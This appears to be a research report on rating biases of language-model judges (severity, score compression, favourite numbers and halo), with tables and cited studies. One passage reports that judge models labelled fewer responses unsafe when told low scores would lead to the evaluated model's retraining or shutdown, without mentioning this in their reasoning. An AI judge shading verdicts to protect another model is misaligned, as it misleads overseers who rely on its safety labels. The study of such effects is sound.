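All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain, but they did not all go in the same direction, even between successive versions of Sonnet. Agreement with humans also changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same while severity drifted. He used the models through a hosted service, so changes to the provider's software may have contributed.

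Subtracting two scores cancels a judge's severity only if the same version of the same judge gave both. Otherwise, severity can affect the preference label. If a pipeline scored one response with Sonnet 4.5 last year and its rival with Sonnet 4.6 today, the difference in severity would give the first response a 133-point advantage on the ENEM scale.

Rewording the rubric changed the order of the judges from most lenient to most severe more in English than in Portuguese. Sunkavalli had the judges score some of the essays with a paraphrased rubric and compared the two orders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of judges keeps its order and 0 if as many pairs switch as stay. In Portuguese τ was .89, which corresponds to about 52 of the 55 pairs keeping their order. In English it was .56, or about 43 pairs, below the .8 threshold set in advance. The judges still differed widely under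 the new English wording, so the finding that they differ is more secure than any claim about which one is strictest.

### Other studies of judge severity

An earlier Rasch study found less dramatic differences between models and humans. In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) had two certified examiners and ten models, ranging from ChatGPT 3.5 to DeepSeek R1, give overall scores from 0 to 6 to 120 Chinese texts written by 30 American college students. Newer models have since replaced those tested. Severity was as follows, with the average rater set at 0:

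| Rater | Severity in logits |
|---|---|
| Second human rater | −0.81 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 |
| First human rater | −0.20 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 |

Gemini 2.0 gave an average of 2.5 points and the second human rater 3.9. As in the audit, the human raters were generally more lenient than the models, but they also differed from each other by about 0.6 logits. Sunkavalli's calculation, applied to these figures, shows that the standard deviation of the models' severity is only about 1.1 times the one implied by the two humans. For the scores on separate criteria, where the two humans nearly agreed, the ratio is about 6. These ratios, like the audit's figure of 8 to 15, depend on one pair of people and could change a great deal with a different pair.

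The first human rater had also prepared the models with guidance and scored examples, so this rater's scores are not an independent standard. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), Jiao and colleagues say that the sample is too small to rank the models.

When high scores mean that a comment is hateful, a judge that is lenient in the Rasch sense flags comments more readily. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on a hate speech scale of this kind, derived from the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine were more lenient than the median human. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (r = .52). Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less ready to flag. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up to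 the next more hateful score fell by nearly half.

The judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* scored much closer to human raters. Laurène Vaugrante and Thilo Hagendorff asked ten models to rate the sentiment and toxicity of more than 500 short sentences each, with three levels of detail in the prompt and four scales. Converted to a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' average scores differed from the human ones by 0.11 points on average. Short sentences probably leave less room for different standards than essays do, but no study in this report has compared the two using the same judges.

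The exception was toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, where judges rated sentences 0.31 points too high on average. For some judges, changing the scale alone moved the average by as much as 0.93 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read 0 as "neutral", meaning no toxicity, when it is the middle of the scale. A sentence that isn't toxic at all should get a 1 on a scale from 1 to 7, which corresponds to −3. A judge that gives it a 0 has given it the equivalent of a 4. The error shrank when a longer prompt explained what the scores meant, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

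In a second task, the same ten models checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. They were right 96.5% of the time on average. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of their mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed prompt, so the longer instructions made the judges stricter without making them noticeably more accurate. The correct labels came partly from the judges' own consensus, which may inflate the measured accuracy.

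### When someone's pay depends on the score

If managers' motives explain human leniency, people should rate more generously when the score affects someone's pay, but a judge model should not. Rilke and Sliwka tested this in their third study, using data from an earlier experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka.

Workers on a crowdsourcing site transcribed 100 hard-to-read images of text, ten per page. Raters saw a worker's result for one random page, along with the average and spread for all workers, and estimated the worker's overall performance from 0 to 100. Some raters were also told that the worker would receive $1 plus two cents per rating point. GPT-5-mini received the same information as the human raters. For a worker who transcribed four of the ten images correctly, the fitted results imply these average ratings.

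| | Rating has no effect on pay | Rating sets a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 41 | 51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 41 |

The bonus raised human ratings by 9.7 points and changed the model's by less than a tenth of a point. Without the bonus, people and the model gave the same average rating, so in this experiment the human leniency came almost entirely from the bonus. Prendergast and Topel's equation predicts this difference between raters who care about the worker and a model that doesn't. The human raters also varied much more among themselves, and the model's ratings were closer to the workers' true performance even without the bonus.

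The test used only one model and a task with a nearly arithmetical answer, which left little room for leniency. Other judges have responded to statements about consequences when the task was less clear-cut. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some runs, they added one sentence telling the judge that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that had written the responses. In others, they told the judge that high scores would lead to that model's release to millions of users.

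The judges usually became more lenient. The largest change was in a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses to one set of prompts. The share it labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when it was given the sentence about release to millions of users, which ought to make a careful judge stricter. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences.

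Gupta and colleagues suspect that training has taught the models to avoid conflict, but they did not test this. None of their conditions added a sentence that did not mention consequences, so some of the change may come from the extra text. Their headline count, 58 of 72 comparisons with equal or greater leniency, includes cases that could not have become more lenient, such as refusals that one judge had never labelled unsafe. Their results show that a model judge, which has no pay or colleagues to protect, can still give different verdicts when the prompt mentions consequences. Leaving such information out of a judge's prompt is safer.

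### Strict with students, generous to models

Most of the judges above rated student essays more strictly than people did, but judges often appear lenient toward text written by models. In a study by Rilke and Sliwka, GPT-5-mini rated job applications that another copy of the model had been told to write at five levels of quality. It mostly gave those in the lowest fifth a 2 or a 3 instead of a 1. Such leniency cancels out when a preference pair contains two model responses that benefit equally from it, but it could decide the label when one response is from a human and the other from a model.

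Language models do not always grade students strictly. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) studied essays from trial runs of Estonia's national exams and found that the automated scores tended to fall within the range of the human assessors' scores.

Judge models may score model essays generously because those essays meet the rubric better. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three human readers scored Korean essays out of 100, and the model essays averaged 18.35 points more than the student essays. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling, while the students scored highest or tied for highest on creativity and natural phrasing. The comparison included only six student essays, but it shows that a preference for model text can come from what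 a rubric rewards.

Judges may also penalise language errors more heavily than people do. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports that models took account of spelling and grammar mistakes that human raters seemed to overlook, and that ChatGPT was stricter than the humans overall. In the conference paper *Judging the Judges*, a model matched a human expert's average severity but was stricter on language conventions and more lenient on the development of ideas. Penalising errors more heavily would lower the scores of student essays relative to model-written ones, which rarely contain such mistakes. Whether this explains the low totals is untested, but researchers could check by correcting the mistakes in student essays and having the same judges score them again.

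Two other explanations are also untested. Teachers may allow for a student's age and the time limit, while a judge may compare the essay with polished adult writing. Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. In the exam-question task, Gemini 3.7 Flash judged answers that were all written by another Gemini model, and nearly all of its mistakes were wrong answers it accepted. Vaugrante and Hagendorff mention self-preference as a possible cause, but they had no answers from other sources to check whether Gemini 3.7 Flash was stricter with those.

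The inheritance view from the previous section does not easily explain the strict judges. If models had simply learned leniency from human appraisals, they should have been lenient with students too. However, Rilke and Sliwka expect inherited leniency mainly where the standard is vague, and an essay rubric that lists faults may be specific enough to suppress it. Testing whether the rubric explains the strictness would require the same judges to apply one rubric to student and model essays that experts had rated equally good.

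## Central tendency and range restriction: why scores bunch together

Correcting a judge's severity fixes its average score, but the judge can still score good and bad responses too much alike. Its scores may bunch at the midpoint of the scale, near the top, or in any other narrow band. In this invented example, three judges score responses that deserve 1, 3 and 5.

| | Deserves 1 | Deserves 3 | Deserves 5 | Average |
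|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunches at the midpoint | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Bunches near the top | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Bunches low on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Each judge's score rises by half a point when the deserved score rises by one, a slope of 0.5. A slope below 1 means the judge compresses the scale. All three judges restrict the range, but only the judge with an average of 3 shows central tendency. The other two compress the scale equally, but one is lenient and the other is severe. Subtracting one point from the lenient judge's scores, or adding one to the severe judge's, would make them identical to the scores of the judge who averages 3.

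As with leniency, showing compression requires reference scores. In *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), nine models rated answers to job interview questions on a five-step scale. Of 4,600 ratings, 77.2% were "Leaning Hire", the middle step, and none were "No Hire", the lowest. The ratings were about as varied as an even split between two categories. But the only ten answers rated all came from one popular interview guide, and no person rated them, so they may have been similar in quality.

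Bunching near the top is just as ambiguous. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored 2,284 responses on a scale from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9% of them a 5. The model had also written the responses, many of them to maths and science questions with known answers, and a large share may have deserved full marks.

### Scoring drawings of clocks

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* provides a better test because its drawings already had human scores. In the Clock Drawing Test, which is used to screen for cognitive impairment, a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers selected 100 drawings for each score from 1 to 5, and all 97 they had for 0. Because the 597 drawings covered the scale almost evenly, a judge could not do well just by favouring the middle.

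GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored every drawing using a short description of each score. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the four, but it missed most of the drawings at both ends of the scale. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| GPT-5's score | 97 drawings that deserved 0 | 100 drawings that deserved 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 22 |
| One point towards the middle | 57 | 60 |
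| Further towards the middle | 6 | 18 |

A common accuracy measure did not show this pattern. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings, compared with 91% for a vision model fine-tuned on scored clocks. The vision model's errors had no consistent direction. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of the drawings and the vision model on 25.6%. GPT-5's slope was also 0.049 lower (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096).

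That difference in slope is small, and part of it may come from GPT-5's lower accuracy. No drawing can score below 0 or above 5, so any error at either end of the scale moves the score towards the middle. GPT-5 made larger errors overall (0.67 points on average, against 0.52), so we would expect more errors in that direction even if it had no tendency to avoid the extremes.

Gemini's scores were low as well as compressed. It gave a 5 to only 3 of the 100 drawings that deserved one, and it gave a 3 or lower to about 72% of the drawings that deserved a 4 or 5.

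GPT-5's use of the top score suggests that it couldn't tell the drawings human raters scored 4 from those they scored 5. It gave a 5 about equally often to both groups, to 26 of the 4s and 22 of the 5s. The researchers argue that it could have used the top score but avoided it. However, a judge that merely avoided 5s would give fewer of them, and most would still go to the best drawings. GPT-5 could tell the difference at the bottom of the scale, where it gave a 0 to 34 of the drawings that human raters scored 0 and only 2 of those they scored 1. It seems to have kept the lowest score for the clearest cases. The prompt may have encouraged this by introducing every image as a clock drawing, when a 0 meant that the drawing was not recognisable as a clock.

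The researchers then changed the prompt in two ways. They added 30 scored drawings, five for each score, in case GPT-5 stayed near the middle because it had no examples of a 0 or a 5. They also removed the medical language, in case it was making the model avoid extreme scores.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | Average error | True 0s scored 0 | True 5s scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
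| With 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without clinical wording | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples more than doubled accuracy on the best drawings, but they barely helped on the worst, and the scores remained compressed. Removing the clinical wording made the scores less accurate. However, that version also told GPT-5 to act as an expert in image quality and stated that the clock should show 11:10, which the original prompt did not mention. A judge looking for image quality and the exact time might well give fewer 5s, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical language.

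GPT-5 showed the same pattern on 386 drawings from patients in Thailand. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences teaches models to avoid extreme ratings, as the inheritance view would predict, but they did not test this.

### Regression to the mean

A judge can also appear to compress the scale because of errors in the human scores. Suppose that essays deserve a 3 on average and that each human score reflects partly quality and partly luck. The essays that received a 5 will include some that deserved a 4 and were lucky. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If it is .64, the essays with a human score of x deserve, on average,

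3 + 0.64 × (x − 3).

A perfect judge would give an average of 4.28 to the essays that people scored 5 and 1.72 to those they scored 1, so it would look 0.72 points too harsh on the top group and 0.72 points too generous on the bottom group. This effect is called regression to the mean.

In the Portuguese results of Sunkavalli's audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth, on a 1,000-point scale. Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper limits because the essays were sorted by the same human score that the judges were compared against.

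Each English essay had two independent human scores. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. Essays that the first rater had scored too high by chance were no more likely than others to be scored too high by the second, so an accurate judge would no longer look harsh on the highest-scoring essays. He also compared the two human raters in the same way. Where the judges compressed the scale, the human comparison sloped in the opposite direction, so the sorting had not created the compression.

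For each set of essays, the table gives the median judge's slope as a share of the score range. The slope measures how the gap between the judge's and the second rater's scores changes with essay quality. Zero means no compression, and a negative slope means compression. The severity column averages Sunkavalli's figures for the 11 judges.

| Essay set | Slope of the gap | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
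| Set 7 | −27% | 31% below the human raters |
| Set 1 | −14% | 24% below |
| Set 2 | No consistent slope | 14% below |
| Set 8 | +8% | 8% below |

All 11 judges compressed the differences between weak and strong essays in sets 1 and 7. On set 8, which contains long narratives, the typical judge exaggerated those differences. The same judges scored all three sets, so a fixed tendency to avoid extreme scores can't fully explain the compression.

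The judges' scores were most compressed on the sets where the judges were most severe. This may be because scores can't go below the minimum, so a strict judge can take two points off an essay that deserves a 5 but not off one that deserves the minimum. Compression could also make a judge look severe, since a judge that marks down only the good essays will have a low average. With just four sets, the pattern may be a coincidence.

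### Essays by English learners

Compression and severity also occurred together on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The judges scored 258 essays from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar and vocabulary. Two trained raters had scored every essay.

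The slopes ranged from 0.29 for one of two versions of Jev to 0.44 for Gemini. When Rao and Callison-Burch predicted one human rater's scores from the other's, the slope was only 0.50, because the raters often disagreed. The judges were compared with the average of both raters, which contains less random error than a single rating, so a judge as accurate as one human rater should have a slope above 0.50. Comparing the judges' slopes with 0.50 therefore understates how much they compressed the scale.

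The judges' scores bunched low, not in the middle. The human raters gave a 4 or 5 in 25.4% of their ratings, while no judge did so in more than 4.2%. One version of Jev most often gave a 2 to essays with a human score of 3, 4 or 5. Adding one point to all its scores raised its exact agreement with the human scores from 13.4% to 50.4%. Except where scores are already at the top of the scale, adding a point doesn't change the gaps between them, so the differences between weak and strong essays remained too small.

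Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters had learned in training what to expect from English learners. A judge without that training might compare "some errors in grammar" with the writing of native speakers and give a lower score. This explains the low average more directly than it explains the low slope. They also consider a shared reluctance to award top scores as a possible cause, and say that they can't separate the causes with their data.

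The best version of a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, agreed exactly with the human score on 51.0% of ratings, close to the 51.4% agreement between the two human raters. But it gave a 4 or 5 only 10.8% of the time, so a judge can match human agreement rates while still giving too few high scores.

### When compression is the best guess

As Cronbach showed, an uncertain judge can reduce its error by bunching its scores, so a low slope may not be a fault even with a perfect reference. Suppose that deserved scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge's impression of each response contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.75. The reliability of its impressions is then

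1² / (1² + 0.75²) = 0.64.

An impression of 5 is more likely to come from a good response that it overrated than from an excellent one that it underrated, because there are more good responses than excellent ones. The score with the smallest average squared error is therefore

3 + 0.64 × (impression − 3).

This is the formula for regression to the mean, with the judge's impression in place of the human score. A response that deserves a 5 makes an impression of 5 on average, so its expected score is 4.28, while one that deserves a 1 has an expected score of 1.72. The slope of 0.64 looks like central tendency, but this adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, reduces the average squared error from 0.56 to 0.36.

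Shrinking scores towards an average improves accuracy only if both the average and the amount of shrinkage are right. The ELLIPSE judges get the average wrong, since their scores bunch well below the human mean. They might be shrinking towards an estimate of essay quality in general, which would be a sensible method, but the estimate is too low for these essays.

To check whether a judge compresses its scores too much, researchers can group responses by the judge's score and average the human reference scores in each group. If the responses the judge scored 4 have an average reference score of 4, and the same holds for its other scores, its uncertainty fully accounts for the compression. If its 4s average 4.6 and its 2s average 1.4, it compressed the scores too much. Random errors in the human scores largely cancel out within each group, so regression to the mean is much less of a problem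 with this method. However, the result applies only to the mix of responses tested, and a test set balanced across all scores may contain far more extreme cases than the judge would normally see.

The clock results allow part of this check. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and 22 that deserved a 5, so the drawings it scored 5 deserved at most 4.46 on average. A judge that shrank its scores too much toward the middle would have given a 5 only to drawings that clearly deserved it, so GPT-5's problem at the top of the scale was telling the drawings apart.

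### Favourite numbers

Scores may also bunch on numbers that a model tends to pick regardless of quality. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by labelling the same five-step scale 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. Small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families rated news summaries that already had human scores. If scores depended only on quality, a model should choose the same step for a given summary however the steps are labelled.

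With the labels 0–4, the two smaller Qwen models assigned the highest probability to 2, the middle step. With the labels 2–6, they still favoured 2, although it was now the lowest step. Part of that result may be an artefact, because Fujinuma recorded any answer without a readable score as the lowest score. The Llama models favoured 4 on the 2–6 scale, but 4 is also the middle step, so that result alone could reflect either a preference for the number or central tendency.

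Changing the labels also changed how well the judges ranked the summaries. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings of coherence.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 14B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | .38 | .45 | .46 |
| 1–5 | .31 | .47 | .47 |
| 2–6 | .26 | .31 | .43 |
| 3–7 | .43 | .34 | .40 |

The correction in the last column is contrastive decoding. It relies on a smaller model from the same family, which shares the larger model's favourite numbers but is much worse at judging summaries. For each possible score, the method computes

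log p(large model) − λ · log p(small model)

and picks the score with the highest result. Suppose the large model gives a 4 a probability of 50% and a 5 a probability of 40%, while the small model gives them 60% and 20%. Without correction, the judge would write 4. With λ = 0.5, the results are −0.44 for 4 and −0.11 for 5, so it writes 5. The small model's strong preference for 4 counts as evidence that the number is popular, not that the summary deserves it.

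The correction raised the average correlation for Qwen2.5 14B across the four sets of labels from .39 to .44. The average for Llama 3.1 8B also rose, but its correlation fell slightly on the 0–4 and 3–7 scales. The method requires access to both models' probabilities, and Fujinuma did not test any model with more than 14 billion parameters.

Kim and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5-mini, favours certain numbers. They told it to score responses within a given range, without describing what each number meant, and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the responses a 7.0, which converts to 80. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most common score was 4.6, which converts to 90. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, 81.5% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from those it gave on an ordinary scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from 6.0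 to 7.0, which is just as wide but starts and ends on whole numbers, only 16.0% did.

GPT-5-mini could use the unusual maximum of a 6.2–7.2 scale when told what it was for. Kim and colleagues instructed it to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. For maths problems, this reduced the share of scores more than 10 points away from those on the 0–5 scale from 64.8% to 3.2%. For open-ended requests, where it is less obvious what a perfect answer looks like, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

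Some models were much more sensitive to the scale than others. Kim and colleagues also compared scores on a scale from 0 to 5 with scores on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48 for 17 judges. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger judges were mostly less sensitive. When GPT-5-mini scored responses from eight models on six scales, the average scores changed but the models' ranking did not.

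### Telling shrinkage from favourite numbers

Shrinkage and favourite numbers lead to different predictions, which researchers could test on one judge and one set of responses.

| Test | If the judge shrinks its scores | If it favours certain numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the steps from 1–5 to 2–6 | Scores bunch at the same step | Scores bunch at the same number |
| Make the responses harder to assess, for example by blurring the drawings | Compression increases | Compression stays about the same |
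| Tell the judge truthfully that most responses in the batch are excellent | Scores bunch higher on the scale | Scores bunch at the same number |
| Average the reference scores for each score the judge gives | The averages match the judge's scores | The averages may differ from the judge's scores |

Reversing the scale is another form of relabelling. When the judge is told about the batch, it must not be given a quota for each score, because following a quota would change its scores whatever had caused the bunching.

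The results do not all favour one explanation. The small Qwen models kept choosing the same number when its meaning changed, which shrinkage doesn't predict. But a favourite number can't explain why the interview ratings bunched on "Leaning Hire", because those judges chose between words. The 30 scored clocks made GPT-5 more accurate and its scores less compressed, as shrinkage predicts, but they also showed GPT-5 which number belonged to which kind of drawing. Neither the clock study nor the ELLIPSE study relabelled the steps, which would be the most direct way to find out whether favourite numbers still matter for larger models when the prompt describes every score.

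Whether a correction helps depends on why the scores bunch together. If a judge uses certain numbers too often, correcting for that can make its scores more accurate. If it shrinks its scores by the right amount, stretching them to look more like human scores would increase its average squared error. In the example above, dividing the distance from 3 by 0.64 would restore the judge's original impressions and raise the error from 0.36 back to 0.56. Neither shrinking nor stretching changes which of two responses scores higher, so for preference labels this kind of compression matters mainly when rounding turns small differences into ties.

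## Halo: whether separate criteria receive separate judgments

A judge can use the full scale and still fail to separate the criteria. If its scores for truthfulness and clarity almost always rise and fall together, the correlation may come from halo error, where a general impression influences both scores, or from true halo, where the more truthful responses really are clearer.

In this invented example, truthfulness and clarity each have a variance of 1 and correlate at ρ. The judge likes some responses more than others because of their layout, and this general impression adds the same amount to both scores. Layout has nothing to do with either quality. If the impression has a variance of v and each score also contains random error with a variance of e, the two scores correlate at

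(ρ + v) / (1 + v + e).

| | True correlation (ρ) | General impression (v) | Random error (e) | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without halo | .50 | 0 | 0 | .50 |
| The same judge, on responses whose qualities go together more | .75 | 0 | 0 | .75 |
| Judge with halo | .50 | 1 | 0 | .75 |
| Judge with halo and random error | .50 | 1 | 1 | .50 |

Two of these judges give scores that correlate at .75. One of them rates both qualities perfectly, while half of the variance in the other's scores comes from layout. For the judge in the last row, random error lowers the correlation back to its true value, so even a researcher who knew that value would find nothing wrong with the judge.

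Human ratings don't establish the true correlation between criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch report that correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at .94 in HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot replies rated by people. Incorrect replies may seldom be helpful, or the raters may have based one score on the other. A judge that reproduced the .94 correlation would match the human ratings in either case.

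### The argument for a moratorium

In 1993, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt reviewed the research on halo and concluded that several claims psychologists had held for most of the twentieth century were wrong or problematic: that halo was common, that it was a rater error with a true and an illusory part, that it inflated correlations because a general evaluation influenced specific ones, and that it did harm and should be removed. They proposed that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures, because nobody had found a way to separate true from illusory halo and the consequences of halo were often unclear.

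As with human raters, a correlation between a judge model's scores on different criteria may reflect halo or a real correlation between the qualities being rated. How much halo matters depends on what developers do with the scores. If they average the criteria, errors on separate criteria may cancel out, although halo can also reverse a preference. If they use only the truthfulness score to check whether a new model makes more factual mistakes, a judge that rewards fluent writing on every criterion will mislead them.

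But the moratorium concerned indices, and judge models make experiments much easier. Researchers can make a written response worse on one criterion, leave the rest of it unchanged, and have the model rate it again with no memory of the first rating. No organisation can make an employee less punctual without changing anything else about them, or have their manager forget the earlier rating. These experiments give better evidence of halo than any correlation between criteria.

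### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the highest correlations. It studies Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that users had put to chatbots. The judge compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and the prompt tells it not to mix the criteria. It then considers how much each criterion should count for the question at hand and gives an overall verdict. All six verdicts use a five-step scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better.

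The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, which newer models have replaced. The rank correlation between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above .93. Feuer and colleagues concluded that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

True halo could account for much of this. The answers came from models as different as GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers are probably worse in almost every way. Feuer and colleagues also don't say whether they correlated the scores of individual answers or each model's averages. Averages would correlate more strongly, because averaging cancels out much of the random error in individual scores.

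They then tried to predict the overall verdict from the five criterion scores, first with a weighted sum and then with a formula that also allowed for nonlinear effects and interactions between criteria. The table shows the share of variance in the overall verdict that neither formula explained.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
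| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

This result does not fit a simple halo account. If one general impression had determined all six verdicts, the criterion scores would have predicted the overall verdict almost perfectly.

One possible reason is that the judges weighted the criteria differently for each question, as the prompt asked, which a formula with fixed weights can't capture. But this explanation holds only if an answer's five scores differed, since any weighted average of nearly identical scores is about the same. The correlations above .93 would then have to be between models' average scores, and the judges would have separated the criteria better than those correlations suggest.

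Another possible reason is lost data. The software recorded a tie when it could not find a verdict in the judge's text, which happened with about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion verdicts in the two set-ups in the table. If the overall verdict was readable in those cases, it would appear unrelated to the criteria. Lost data can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, though, because the software missed only 0.06% of its verdicts. Feuer and colleagues think the judges based their overall verdicts partly on something outside the rubric.

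They also had judges assess correctness, conciseness and style separately, to check whether scoring everything in one output had caused the problems. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so they concluded that scoring the criteria together was not the cause. This is a weak test for halo because it covered only the rankings, which can stay the same while the correlations between criteria fall.

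Overall scores were far more predictable in *What makes the whole?* (Bhat and Varma, 2026), which tested four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The criterion scores explained 75.5% to 93.4% of the variance in the overall score. A judge that carefully combined separate judgments would produce this result, but so would a judge with severe halo, because nearly identical scores predict one another well.

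Bhat and Varma ranked the criteria by their apparent influence on the overall score and compared the order with the one implied by human ratings. The two orders had little in common (Kendall's τ was between −.07 and .20). They also made one trait of a text worse at a time, and found that a judge's overall score could fail to respond properly to these changes even when it was easy to reconstruct from the scores on separate criteria. The structure of the rubric accounted for 38.4% of the variation in how judges combined criteria, and the choice of model accounted for 2.2%. Differences between rubrics may therefore explain part of the contrast with Arena-Hard Auto.

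### Changing one quality and watching the others

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model fine-tuned for evaluation. The experiment started with 1,000 well-written summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. GPT-4 then produced 18 altered versions of each text. Each version damaged one quality, for example by adding spelling mistakes or contradicting the source. Human annotators checked a sample to establish which criteria each change should affect. With detailed definitions, their judgments matched the design in 94.4% of cases.

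The table shows how many points GPT-3.5 took off, on average, for three of the changes.

| Change to the text | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | Freedom from contradiction | Freedom from unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Added details that the source does not support | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 2.17 |

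When a text contained a conflicting fact, GPT-3.5 rated its grammar 2.78 points lower, even though such a fact doesn't make a text less grammatical. This drop was about three quarters as large as the drop for contradiction. The result is close to the strong form of halo that Nisbett and Wilson described, because GPT-3.5 had all the information it needed to judge the grammar separately. Unsupported details had much less effect on unrelated criteria, so GPT-3.5 did not simply mark the whole text down for every flaw.

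GPT-4 detected the intended flaws better than GPT-3.5, but it also lowered its scores on unrelated criteria more. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and unstably. Having them list specific problems first, or check their own assessment afterwards, did not reliably help either. With no criterion in the prompt, the models still reacted strongly to grammar mistakes and contradictions. Hu and colleagues concluded that this sensitivity was part of how the models evaluate text by default. All three models are now old, so the results are not a measure of current judges.

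In *Blinded by Context* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), models rated fictional applicants for three jobs on ten questions about their education, technical skills, experience and communication. Some saw only a job description and a résumé. Others also saw a text about the applicant's hobbies or an invented social-media picture, neither of which was meant to show ability to do the job.

The hobby texts mostly had little effect, although Llama 3.1 8B lowered an applicant's total by 4.7 points when the hobby was baking. Pictures had larger effects. GPT-4o added 1.9 points for a portrait in an office and subtracted 0.2 for a picture of the applicant cooking. LLaVA-OneVision 72B, an open model, added between 3.5 and 5.7 points for every one of the 25 kinds of picture. Its education scores also rose, although the résumé stated the applicant's education and a picture could not change it.

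The comparison did not include a neutral picture, such as a plain grey square. Since LLaVA-OneVision gave higher scores whatever the picture showed, some of the increase may come simply from having a picture in the prompt. Some scenes, such as giving a presentation or working at a whiteboard, might also be weak evidence of relevant experience.

The researchers counted a change in scores as halo only if a statistical test attributed all of it to the model's written reasoning moving away from the résumé. Most of GPT-4o-mini's increases did not meet this definition, although some exceeded 2.5 points. The test assumes that the written reasoning reflects what influenced the score. That is doubtful, since DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned the consequences that shifted its safety verdicts in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. The score changes themselves are therefore better evidence of halo than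 the number of cases that met the definition.

The endorsement experiment in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* is weaker evidence of halo between criteria because it had no separate criteria. A language model repeatedly chose which of the same two business models was more likely to succeed. The paper describes the effect of famous backers as a halo effect, but the experiment shows only that a famous name can influence an overall verdict.

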